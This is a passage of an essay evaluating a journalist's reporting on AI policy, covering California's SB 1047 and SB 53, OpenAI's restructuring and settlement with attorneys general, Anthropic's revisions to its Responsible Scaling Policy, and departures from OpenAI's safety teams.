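The article is strongest where it traces how claims spread. In early August Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that the "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community. Within days CalChamber (2024), the Chamber of Commerce's news service, cited a Fortune commentary by "a renowned computer scientist" against the bill. Several members of Congress also wrote to Newsom with objections. Nancy Pelosi cited both Li and the members of Congress when she opposed the bill,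 and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the members in its own letter. Hashim and Lovely assembled this chain from public statements, and it shows that several judgements that looked independent partly rested on one another.

They also told readers that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's new $1 billion company, an investment her op-ed hadn't mentioned. Lovely had already reported this in The Nation on 15 August. Fortune's readers should have been told about the investment, because the firm was leading the campaign that the op-ed helped. But the investment doesn't show that Li was wrong, or that she took her argument from the firm rather than from the bill, which still had the muddled shutdown clause at that point.

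Hashim and Lovely were less forthcoming about a source who supported the bill. To rebut the claim that nobody had seriously consulted AI experts, they wrote that Dan Hendrycks, "an accomplished AI researcher", had contributed to it. Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill. His connection was public, but an article that faulted Li for leaving out an interest should have included his. Their stronger evidence, in the same paragraph, was that more than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had backed the bill.

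Hashim and Lovely treated the members of Congress more harshly than the documents justify. The members claimed that the bill required companies to follow voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and that this guidance didn't exist yet. Hashim and Lovely wrote that the members had "joined in on the lies" and quoted one of the bill's sponsors, who said both claims were wrong. But the California Legislature's text of 5 June did require developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included the agency's. By August, developers were only expected to consider such guidance. The members were probably working carelessly from an old draft rather than lying.

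A lie is a statement the speaker knows is false. The article shows that several statements were false, but it seldom shows what the speakers knew. It comes closest with Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. In 2023 the firm told President Biden that the problem of understanding how AI models work inside had been "resolved". Casado later retracted this but left the claim pinned to his Twitter profile. Leaving it there misled people, but Hashim and Lovely went too far when they called the retraction "confessing the lie", because people also retract honest mistakes.

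The strong language was arguably justified, because Andreessen Horowitz had lawyers, had read the bill closely and kept repeating a claim that the text contradicted. Calling such a claim "disputed" may lead readers to assume that both sides have a point, and that confusion benefits the side with more money for publicity. Hashim and Lovely named their opponents, quoted them and asked the firm and Casado for comment, though neither replied. Hashim had also been open about favouring regulation.

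The article can be criticised for checking only one side and for ending with an accusation that its subjects chose profit over truth. It mentions that Timothy B. Lee and Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, had criticised the bill in good faith, but doesn't describe their arguments. Ball wrote a post after the veto, quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten, that proposed splitting the bill up and looking for agreement separately on audits, whistleblower protection or transparency. Andreessen Horowitz didn't respond when asked for comment, but its 14-page letter to Wiener, which the article doesn't mention, answered several of the article's accusations.

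Some of that letter was unrelated to the disputed claims. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would unconstitutionally burden trade between states, that it reached developers with no connection to California, and that existing law already banned the attacks it was meant to prevent. The firm also objected to regulating the development of a technology instead of its use. *Lies and deception* doesn't report that the firm raised these objections, which are ordinary disagreements about law and policy. Even the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which strongly supported the bill, had agreed with critics that developers couldn't sensibly judge a model's dangers before training it, and doubted that they could guarantee a model's safety after someone else had heavily fine-tuned it.

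The article uses reporting methods to reach an advocate's verdict. Its findings would have held up under a milder headline. Brookings reached most of the same conclusions but called the claims "misrepresentations", which doesn't imply that anyone knew they were false. That wording is also safer for a small publisher, because a writer who alleges a lie may have to defend a claim about what someone knew.

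### SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which drew on a report from a group of experts Newsom appointed after the veto. Li helped lead the group. The new bill required the largest AI companies to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protected whistleblowers but created no new liability for harm caused by AI, according to *What They Are Saying*, from Wiener's office. In September lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

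Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, from 5 September 2025, is calmer than the previous year's articles. It reported that the companies had new complaints, about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, and were now raising them mostly in Wiener's office instead of in op-eds. This information came from people who knew about the meetings and wasn't in the public record. The article called the old jail claim misleading, not a lie. It also acknowledged a weakness in the bill. Lawmakers had removed outside audits the week before, so catching a company that broke its promises would depend almost entirely on an employee speaking up.

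This time the article included Ball's views. He saw about a 75% chance that Newsom would sign the bill by the end of September, and thought it worth passing even though it wouldn't do much for public trust in AI companies. Transformer made one basic mistake, reporting that the bill had already passed the Assembly. It removed the claim and added a dated correction.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The industry has since focused on Washington, where it wants a federal law that would override state laws like SB 53.

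## Reporting OpenAI's restructuring from letters and court papers

Lovely has covered OpenAI's attempt to change its legal structure more closely than any other subject. The index page *Reporting on OpenAI's restructuring* lists seven articles, published between 10 February and 28 October 2025. Most are based on public documents, such as a judge's order, an open letter and the terms that regulators set, but one is based on a letter that no other outlet had reported.

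### The nonprofit and its profit caps

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a charity to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that works largely on its own and outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Donors gave the charity $130.5 million, according to an open letter by Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of former employees, lawyers and academics who opposed the restructuring. By 2019 OpenAI wanted billions for computing power, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money.

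The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary, whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI also capped investors' returns at up to 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million under the highest cap could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get everything above that. A cap that high would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, which its founders thought possible.

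In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. After employees and investors revolted, it reinstated him within five days. Investors then reportedly pressed for a more conventional company. In December 2024 OpenAI responded with a plan to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would own some of the company's stock and do charitable work in areas like health care and education. Investors who had put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if the company didn't convert within two years. A later $40 billion round reportedly had a deadline at the end of 2025.

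A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, so a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, does so for the public. Delaware's attorney general had authority because OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and California's because OpenAI holds its charitable assets there. Either could sue to stop the plan.

### How Musk's bid raised the price

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $44 million, lost a struggle to lead it in 2018 and later started a rival, xAI. By early 2025 he was suing to block the restructuring. On 10 February the Wall Street Journal reported that a group he led had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Lovely credited the Journal and explained the bid in *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*. Lovely thought Musk was trying to make the restructuring more expensive, because OpenAI had to pay its nonprofit fair value for whatever the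 nonprofit gave up.

Lovely's figures show how this could work. The Financial Times had reported that the nonprofit might receive around $30 billion. OpenAI was in talks to raise money at a valuation of up to $300 billion, so $30 billion in stock would have been 10% of the company, leaving 90% for everyone else. After Musk offered $97.4 billion, directors who accepted $30 billion would have had to explain to two attorneys general why they had turned down another $67.4 billion. To match his offer in stock, OpenAI would have had to give the nonprofit about 32.5% of the company. The offer could therefore have reduced the other shareholders' stake from 90% to about 67.5%, even if Musk bought nothing.

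Lovely also estimated the price from the premium that buyers pay for control of a company, usually 20–30% of its value and sometimes as much as 70%. For a $300 billion company, that is $60–90 billion, or $210 billion at 70%. These figures cover control alone, but Lovely took Musk's $97.4 billion bid to also cover the profits above the caps. If control was worth $60–90 billion, the bid might have been cheap.

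A bid like this puts pressure on a charity's directors but doesn't bind them, and they can refuse to sell to someone they expect to harm the mission. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, read Musk's motive much as Lovely did. She said in the podcast *Emergency pod* that most people thought he wanted to push OpenAI up to about $100 billion so that it wouldn't succeed "on the cheap".

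### The March ruling

On 4 March, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk a preliminary injunction that would have frozen the restructuring until trial. Many headlines called this a defeat for Musk. Two days later, in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, Lovely used the 16-page ruling to argue that OpenAI was in more trouble than it seemed.

Musk claimed that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit, which would have created a charitable trust. No contract recorded this condition, and the judge called the question a "toss-up". But she added that if a trust existed and had been breached, "the balance of equities would certainly tip towards plaintiffs". Lovely took her to mean that an injunction would be justified if Musk clearly had standing, the right to bring the claim. This goes a little too far, because the judge was only assuming a breach, and the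 balance of equities is only one of the factors a court considers. It compares the harm that an order would do to each side.

Others shared Lovely's reading. NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025) had quoted a Stanford law professor making a similar point the day before, and Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) also called the ruling a win for Musk.

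Lovely's additions came from interviews. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, told him that OpenAI's directors could be personally liable if they put their own interests ahead of the public's. A former OpenAI employee put Musk's chance of winning at over 75%, and possibly 90%, if he had standing. Lovely didn't say why this person was anonymous or whether they had legal training, so the estimate deserves little weight.

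Lovely was more useful on the attorneys general, who ended up setting the terms of the restructuring. The judge had repeatedly pointed out that they had standing whatever happened to Musk's claim, and Lovely told readers to watch them.

### The critics and their open letter

Lovely's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* (17 April) shows that the critics wanted different things. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition of Californian nonprofits, wanted the charity's assets properly valued. The coalition's petition valued them at up to $300 billion, according to Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025). The whole company was valued at $300 billion, so that figure must have included the investors' share.

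A former employee told Lovely that price was the wrong question. The employee gave the example of a nonprofit that controls the Manhattan Project in 1943 and exists to make nuclear technology benefit humanity. No amount of money would help that nonprofit's mission more than keeping control. Dorff agreed, saying he couldn't think of a sum that would let OpenAI's nonprofit pursue its mission better.

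The article's best original reporting is on the board that would have to negotiate for the nonprofit. OpenAI listed ten directors as independent. Lovely found from securities filings, news reports and the startup database Crunchbase that at least seven of those directors or their spouses had significant investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. He named only Bret Taylor, the chair, whose startup was an OpenAI customer, so readers would have to redo the research to check the count.

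Also on 17 April, Not For Private Gain sent its letter to the attorneys general. Lovely obtained the 25-page text and covered it on 23 April, the day it became public, in *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*. The story was labelled "Breaking" but wasn't an exclusive. TIME also covered the letter, in Booth's *OpenAI Wants to Go For-Profit. Experts Say Regulators Should Step In*, as did the Associated Press and Albergotti (2025) in Semafor.

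More than 30 people signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. They argued that the plan would endanger the safeguards Altman had described to Congress in 2023, and that no price could make up for losing control of a company that might build AGI. OpenAI's main defence was that its existing structure made it harder to raise money and hire people. The signatories replied that making these easier would help the mission only if humanity were better off with OpenAI building AGI before its competitors, which they doubted.

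Lovely suggested an exception to the letter's argument that no price would be enough. OpenAI is only one company, so a truly independent nonprofit with $150 billion might do more good by lobbying for binding limits on all AI developers. He admitted that this might sound far-fetched, but it is a reasonable objection. He also disclosed his ties to two organisations connected with the letter's main authors.

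Lovely reported in Obsolete that OpenAI hadn't replied to him. But the company gave Semafor and Fortune a bland statement promising that the nonprofit would be "strengthened" and that any changes would help the public benefit from AI. A company can ignore a one-person newsletter more easily than a large outlet, but the newsletter's writer can check whether the company has answered someone else.

### OpenAI's partial retreat

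On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. O'Brien and Beaty's Associated Press article, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (2025), reported this as a reversal. Lovely was more doubtful in *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, published the same day.

Lovely noticed that Altman had promised "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", which implied an end to the profit caps. Altman argued that caps made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when many would build it. Lovely replied that if OpenAI no longer expected gigantic profits, the caps would never take effect and investors wouldn't care about them. His argument is good but not conclusive, because investors may also dislike a stake that is hard to understand and value, a reason OpenAI's lawyers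 gave later that month.

Other reporters had similar doubts about control. That evening, Oreskovic (2025) asked in *OpenAI's big reversal on its planned restructuring* whether new investors could dilute the nonprofit's stake. The next day, Axios judged in *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) that the nonprofit board was now much more tightly under Altman's control. Lovely went further by making predictions that readers could check.

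### The letter to California's attorney general

On 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers answered the Californian coalition's petition in a 13-page letter to the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Aguilar forwarded the letter to Lovely, who published an exclusive about it on 17 May, *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. The article named Aguilar, so readers knew that Lovely had got the letter from one of OpenAI's opponents. Anyone can now read the letter, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), and compare it with Lovely's account.

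According to Lovely's headline, OpenAI "admitted" that its nonprofit board was about to have much less power. The lawyers wrote nearly the opposite, that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the new company's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. It would also have consent rights over major decisions, including any sale of the company or change to its mission. The power to remove directors was news, because Bloomberg had recently reported that OpenAI hadn't settled the question. Lovely reported that power but left out the consent rights, which would let the nonprofit block some of the things its defenders feared most.

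The lawyers conceded that, under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the public benefit, the interests of people the company affects, and the interests of shareholders. In the old company, the mission came first. Lovely was right to call this a fundamental change, and right that the power to fire directors doesn't change their duties while they serve. But "admitted" makes this sound like a secret, even though the duties come from a public statute and OpenAI had been planning to form a public benefit corporation since December.

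The restructuring changes how OpenAI's mission is enforced. The old subsidiary was a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners can write its managers' duties into a contract. OpenAI's contract put the mission first, and the nonprofit managed the LLC through a company it wholly owned. If executives had put profit ahead of the mission, the nonprofit's board would have had the power and the duty to stop them. If the board had failed to act, an attorney general could have taken it to court.

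In a public benefit corporation, the nonprofit is a shareholder, so it can elect directors but doesn't run the company. The directors may put profit first in a particular case. The nonprofit can fire them, but their replacements will have the same duties and may make the same choice. Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed this out in a follow-up letter in the week of Lovely's article. The attorneys general would still oversee the nonprofit's board, but not the new company's. Only significant shareholders could sue to enforce the public purpose, and no reported Delaware case in more than a decade shows anyone doing so.

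OpenAI could reply that the nonprofit would be a significant shareholder, so it could presumably sue, and that an attorney general could press it to do so. Delaware also lets a company add stricter duties to its certificate of incorporation, its founding document. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require this, and Lovely reported the request. His explanation of the law is close to the group's. Dorff, whom he had quoted as an academic expert in three earlier articles, signed the follow-up.

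OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the nonprofit wasn't converting into anything and would keep control, and that the coalition's petition was therefore attacking a plan that didn't exist. Lovely pointed out that the petition dated from 9 April, when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control, so the coalition had described the plan correctly at the time.

He didn't tell readers of Obsolete about OpenAI's main legal arguments, which may be wrong. The company's lawyers denied that it had diverted charitable assets. They said the nonprofit had received a stake of equal value, based on an independent valuation, when it transferred assets to the subsidiary in 2019. They defended the nonprofit's tax exemption by pointing to the Mozilla Foundation, which owns the for-profit company behind the Firefox browser. They also dismissed Musk's bid as irrelevant, saying that control wasn't changing hands.

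Lovely concentrated on the letter's tone. He wrote that it read more like a rebuttal to Musk's lawsuit and that Musk's name appears nearly twenty times. The count is correct but misleading, because only five of the 19 mentions are in the main text. Most of the rest are case names, headlines and web addresses in the footnotes. Still, the lawyers wrote that the petition's positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors", and Lovely compared this with a friendly email in which OpenAI offered coalition members a partnership "built on trust". He could compare them only because Aguilar had sent him both documents.

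Lovely also checked one of the letter's claims with a source. The petition had attributed employees' support for Altman in November 2023 to their financial stakes, and the lawyers wrote that there was "zero support for that outrageous claim". A former employee who had signed the letter backing Altman told Lovely that staff were about to sell shares at the time and had millions of dollars at stake. This is first-hand evidence that money mattered, but the same person said that many signed because they thought the company would otherwise die.

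The lawyers also disclosed that many potential investors had declined to invest because of OpenAI's structure. Obsolete describes this as "in tension with" a Bloomberg report that investors had wanted more of an earlier funding round than was available. The copy of *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* on the Effective Altruism Forum uses "directly contradicting". The milder wording is better because some investors can refuse a round that others are eager to join.

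### The October settlement

On 28 October both attorneys general announced that they wouldn't oppose the restructuring, provided OpenAI kept to a list of conditions. The table compares the outcome with the old structure and the original plan.

| | Old structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | Nonprofit board, through a company it owns | Board of the new company | Board of the new company, which the nonprofit appoints and can remove |
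| Directors' duty | Mission before profit | Balance mission, people affected and shareholders | The same balance, but only the mission counts on safety and security |
| Investors' profits | Capped | Reportedly uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial share | A capped stake, plus everything above the caps | Stock, amount undecided | 26%, plus more if OpenAI's value grows over tenfold in 15 years |
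| Attorneys general | Can enforce the nonprofit's duties | Would lose oversight of the business | Can go to court over the conditions, and get regular meetings and 21 days' notice of cuts to the nonprofit's rights |

Most of these terms were public that day. California Attorney General Bonta had signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and the Delaware Department of Justice announced its decision in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Fortune (2025) covered Microsoft's side of the deal, which included a contract for OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Lovely's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* added the new company's charter, which he had obtained and posted online. Readers could check which of the protections OpenAI had written into it.

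The safety terms could matter a great deal because a committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist on the nonprofit's board, can halt the release of a model. But apart from Kolter, the same people sit on the nonprofit's board and the company's. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped write the open letter, told readers not to expect much from the nonprofit's power to fire the company's directors, since its board would mostly be firing its own members. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the overlap was less serious because the nonprofit's directors still have a duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce.

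California also required a majority of independent directors but let the new company's board decide who counts as independent. Lovely argued that four of the board's eight members plausibly aren't independent. One is Altman, and the other three run businesses that buy from OpenAI or stand to gain from its success. If Lovely is right, the board has no independent majority.

OpenAI described the result as a simplification. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit was still in charge of the business and could count on "major resources before AGI arrives". He has a fair point about the money, because under the caps the nonprofit's claim on excess profits would have been worth nothing unless OpenAI did extremely well. Its 26% of the stock is valuable even if OpenAI does only moderately well. Altman thanked the attorneys general and said he had told Bonta that OpenAI wouldn't threaten to leave California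 if sued. Lovely noted that, according to the Wall Street Journal, executives had privately discussed leaving.

In October 2024, before Musk's bid, The Information reported that OpenAI's nonprofit would get a stake of at least 25%, then worth $37.5 billion. A year later it got 26%, worth about $130 billion. Almost all of the increase came from OpenAI's higher valuation, so the stake being worth more than Musk had offered doesn't show that his bid worked.

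Critics disagreed about how bad the outcome was, partly because they compared it with different things. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, compared it with the old structure and estimated that the nonprofit lost over $250 billion, assuming it had been entitled to most of OpenAI's future profits. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, though still contrary to the mission. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that other critics thought the deal was full of holes.

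Lovely tried to make both comparisons. He called the terms a relative win on governance and an enormous loss on the profit caps, which seems right. But later in the article he wrote that little had changed from OpenAI's original effort to sideline the nonprofit. That is hard to reconcile with a safety committee that can stop a release and directors who must ignore profit in safety decisions.

### Lovely's four predictions

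In the October article, Lovely checked how his predictions from May had turned out, which few commentators do. He had correctly predicted that the profit caps would disappear, though this was the easiest prediction because Altman had come close to announcing it.

He had also predicted that OpenAI wouldn't have to repay $26.6 billion to investors, because they would accept the new plan in return for an end to the caps. He marked this true because SoftBank, the largest investor in the later round, had approved its remaining $22.5 billion. That approval is good evidence about SoftBank but weaker evidence about the investors behind the earlier $6.6 billion, and it doesn't show that ending the caps persuaded anyone.

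Lovely marked himself wrong for predicting that the nonprofit would get tens of billions of dollars for giving up the caps, because it got stock worth $130 billion. This was a little harsh, because a 26% stake would have been worth $78 billion at OpenAI's May valuation of $300 billion. The main problem with the prediction is that the stock replaced all of the nonprofit's financial interests in OpenAI, so nobody can tell how much of it was payment for the caps.

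The remaining prediction was that the nonprofit would spend most of the money on OpenAI services for governments and other nonprofits, especially those that could cause trouble for the company. Lovely didn't say whether this had come true. The nonprofit had only just received its stock, so October was too early to tell.

### Musk's trial

Musk's lawyer promised to fight on and accused the attorneys general of approving "a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a nine-person jury found in May that Musk had sued too late. Much of the trial was about when he learned of OpenAI's commercial plans. According to PBS, Musk said he had read only the first page of some documents OpenAI had sent him.

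The jury's verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and ended the case at trial. This left the October 2025 structure in place, but The Deep Dive's *What Elon Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit Loss Really Means* points out that she didn't rule on whether the restructuring was lawful.

It also left much of Lovely's legal analysis untested. His March article discussed whether Musk had standing and how strong his claim was, but not the deadline for suing, which decided the case. In October he wrote that, according to the legal experts he had spoken to, the law required OpenAI to prove that restructuring would advance its mission, but no court had ruled on that either.

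On 6 May 2026, before the verdict, the Californian coalition asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI because of trial evidence about possible governance failures, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Musk's missed deadline doesn't stop Bonta from acting, because both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions.

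## Checking labs against their safety promises and legal risks

Unlike the conditions on OpenAI's restructuring, the frontier labs' voluntary safety promises were not enforceable in court in 2025, so a reporter was often the only outsider checking them. The reporter finds the promise in a dated document, finds later conduct that seems to conflict with it, and asks the company to explain. Labs often rewrite their policies, so the hard part is deciding whether the company broke the promise, had already revised or withdrawn it, or never promised quite what the reporter thought.

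### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The more dangerous a model's abilities, the higher its level and the stricter the protections it needed. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if, for example, access to it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe. Anthropic (2023) thought it was too early to work out ASL-4, but committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3".

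On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Lovely checked the current policy and concluded that it didn't define ASL-4. According to the subtitle of his exclusive in Obsolete, Anthropic had released the model "without meeting requirements it previously promised".

The 2023 policy makes this promise in several places, with different wording. Lovely quoted the most general version and took it to mean that Anthropic wouldn't release an ASL-3 model until it had defined ASL-4. A more detailed version sets an earlier deadline. It requires a definition of ASL-4 capabilities and "warning sign" evaluations, which are tests meant to show that a model is getting close to those capabilities, before Anthropic first trains an ASL-3 model. The table shows what happened to the promise, according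 to Anthropic's changelog at the end of the policy.

| Date | Version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | 1.0 | Promises to define ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign tests before training an ASL-3 model |
| 15 October 2024 | 2.0 | "ASL" now refers to a set of protections, and a general argument that a model is safe replaces fixed tests |
| 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | Drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance, and adds a new threshold for biological and similar weapons |
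| 14 May 2025 | 2.2 | Narrows the list of people that ASL-3 security must stop from stealing a model |

The May 2025 policy did describe abilities beyond ASL-3. One threshold was whether a model could enable a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. So the article was wrong to suggest that Anthropic had defined nothing. Lovely's update acknowledged this but correctly pointed out that the policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests. But Anthropic had announced that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4 protections, so it must have tested for this in some way.

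A footnote in the 2023 policy supports Lovely's case. According to the footnote, an ASL refers primarily to a set of safety measures, so "defining ASL-4" could include describing the protections as well as the dangers. In the May 2025 policy, Anthropic left the description of the protections to a future update.

Anthropic's spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed Lovely to the October 2024 revision. That answer was incomplete at best because, according to the changelog, the company didn't drop the promise until 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before it released Opus 4. It explained that dangerous abilities don't come grouped in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections. The reason is sensible, but the timing is the strongest evidence for Lovely's story, and his article doesn't give the date.

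A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Obsolete's article suggested another defence. Anthropic had described the ASL-3 protections as precautionary and hadn't determined that Opus 4 needed them, so perhaps the deadline for keeping the promise never arrived. This defence is weak, because the deadline depended on tests that the 2023 policy deliberately set to trigger before a model became dangerous.

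Anthropic therefore revised its policy rather than breaching it, because it withdrew the promise before releasing the model and recorded the change in the policy, as the 2023 version had required. "Backpedalling" is a fair word, since the company had called the promise a commitment and dropped it shortly before it would have applied. "Quietly" is only partly accurate, because the change appeared in the changelog and a marked-up PDF, but not in the main version history on Anthropic's website. The subtitle is the weakest part, because most readers would read it as an accusation that Anthropic broke a rule still in force.

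Lovely mentioned that Anthropic updated its policy on 14 May, eight days before the release, but not what was in the update. ASL-3 security no longer had to stop "sophisticated insiders", such as an employee with continuing access to the systems that process a model. Previously the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. This change may have mattered more than the promise about ASL-4, because it reduced what Anthropic had to do for Opus 4 itself, while the promise concerned preparation for future models.

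He also accused the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic accountable, of missing a deadline. TIME had reported that the trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but Lovely found only four directors listed on the company's website. The list showed that one seat was empty, but not how many of the four directors the trust had chosen.

Lovely's broader complaint was that a commitment means little if the company can change it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson objected that the board must approve changes, in consultation with the trust. But both are part of Anthropic's own governance, and the policy lets the board decide. Lovely accepted that a safety plan should change as a company learns more, and asked only that the company flag major changes clearly.

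His complaint has held up better than the accusation in the subtitle. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, found that the new version kept some commitments regardless of what competitors do, including at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The rewrite also added a public roadmap of goals. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion of the rewrite on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, with its notes on ASLs in an appendix.

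### Two departures from OpenAI

Reporters can usually confirm that someone has resigned, but the reason is often a guess. On 23 October 2024, Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving his job as OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness. Obsolete's *End of an Era* pointed out the same day that his announcement also said OpenAI was disbanding his team. CNBC reported this too.

The article established that Brundage was leaving and that OpenAI was breaking up the team. The team's economists were moving under OpenAI's chief economist, and the rest to other teams. The article also quoted Brundage's view that neither the world nor any frontier lab was ready for AGI. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that being ready now is different from being on track to be ready in time, a qualification Lovely quoted in full.

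Lovely then suggested that the timing of Brundage's departure might have something to do with the restructuring, and quoted an anonymous X user's inference that executives weren't listening to Brundage. Brundage had given different reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He wanted to have more time and freedom to publish and to be less biased, and he had done much of what he set out to do at the company.

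Lovely suggested that Brundage might be holding back because public criticism could discourage other careful people from joining OpenAI. This is plausible, and Lovely presented it as a hypothesis and admitted that Brundage might have few complaints. But if satisfied and unhappy employees would both write a friendly farewell, we can't tell from the farewell which one Brundage was.

In one place, Lovely went beyond his source by writing that OpenAI was "policing [Brundage's] publications too harshly". Brundage had written that some limits on publishing were reasonable and that he had helped write the company's policies, but that the constraints had become too much for him.

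For the appendix, Lovely checked four papers that Brundage had co-written in 2019 and 2020, and found that only five of the 29 authors then at OpenAI were still there. He warned that some names might appear twice and that five years is a long time at a startup. Without a figure for normal turnover at a similar company, the count is weak evidence about safety. The article also has no comment from OpenAI. The company had given one to CNBC, praising Brundage's plan to do independent research, in a story republished by NBC DFW.

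Some of the readiness team's projects went to a new Mission Alignment team, which Platformer reported that OpenAI later shut down as well. That is better evidence about the company's priorities than Lovely's guesses about Brundage's motives.

Six months later, Lovely found a story in a LinkedIn post by Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had run OpenAI's Preparedness team. The team assesses whether models could cause catastrophes, for instance by helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In the post, dated 14 April 2025, he said he had become an intern on a healthcare team three weeks earlier because he wanted to code again after 11 years. The next day, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that he had left his Preparedness role.

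This time Lovely asked OpenAI, and its answers included new information. A spokesperson told him that the company had put all safety governance under a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, led by Sandhini Agarwal. Several teams now shared the preparedness work. OpenAI hadn't announced Candela's move or the 2024 reassignment of his predecessor, Aleksander Mądry. A former employee told Lovely that even inside OpenAI they could never really tell what safety promises the company had made or whether it had kept them.

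Lovely suggested that the move was part of a decline in OpenAI's commitment to safety. He listed other departures, shorter testing times reported by the Financial Times, and a new model released without a safety report. These support a general concern about the company but don't explain why Candela left. Lovely also noted that OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework shortly after he asked for comment. The timing is suggestive, but the spokesperson said Candela had worked on the new version, so OpenAI had been preparing it before Lovely got in touch.

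Candela's later career fits his own explanation. According to OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), he spent three months coding daily and was the company's head of recruiting by July 2025. He doesn't seem to have fallen out with OpenAI or been pushed aside, so "abruptly" probably makes the move sound more sinister than it was.

The vacancy turned out to be more important. OpenAI went about ten months without a permanent head of preparedness, although the Safety Advisory Group was still working. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Candela's move had left the role without a dedicated permanent head, and in December 2025 OpenAI was advertising the job at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the role in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Lovely had reported the first part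 of this story within a day.

### A "business-ending" lawsuit

In the last article on his list of original reporting, from 25 July 2025, Lovely wrote that Anthropic faced a potentially "business-ending" class action over pirated books, with penalties that "could bankrupt it" and reshape the industry. A month earlier, Judge William Alsup had ruled that training AI on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirate sites. On 17 July, Alsup let authors sue as a class.

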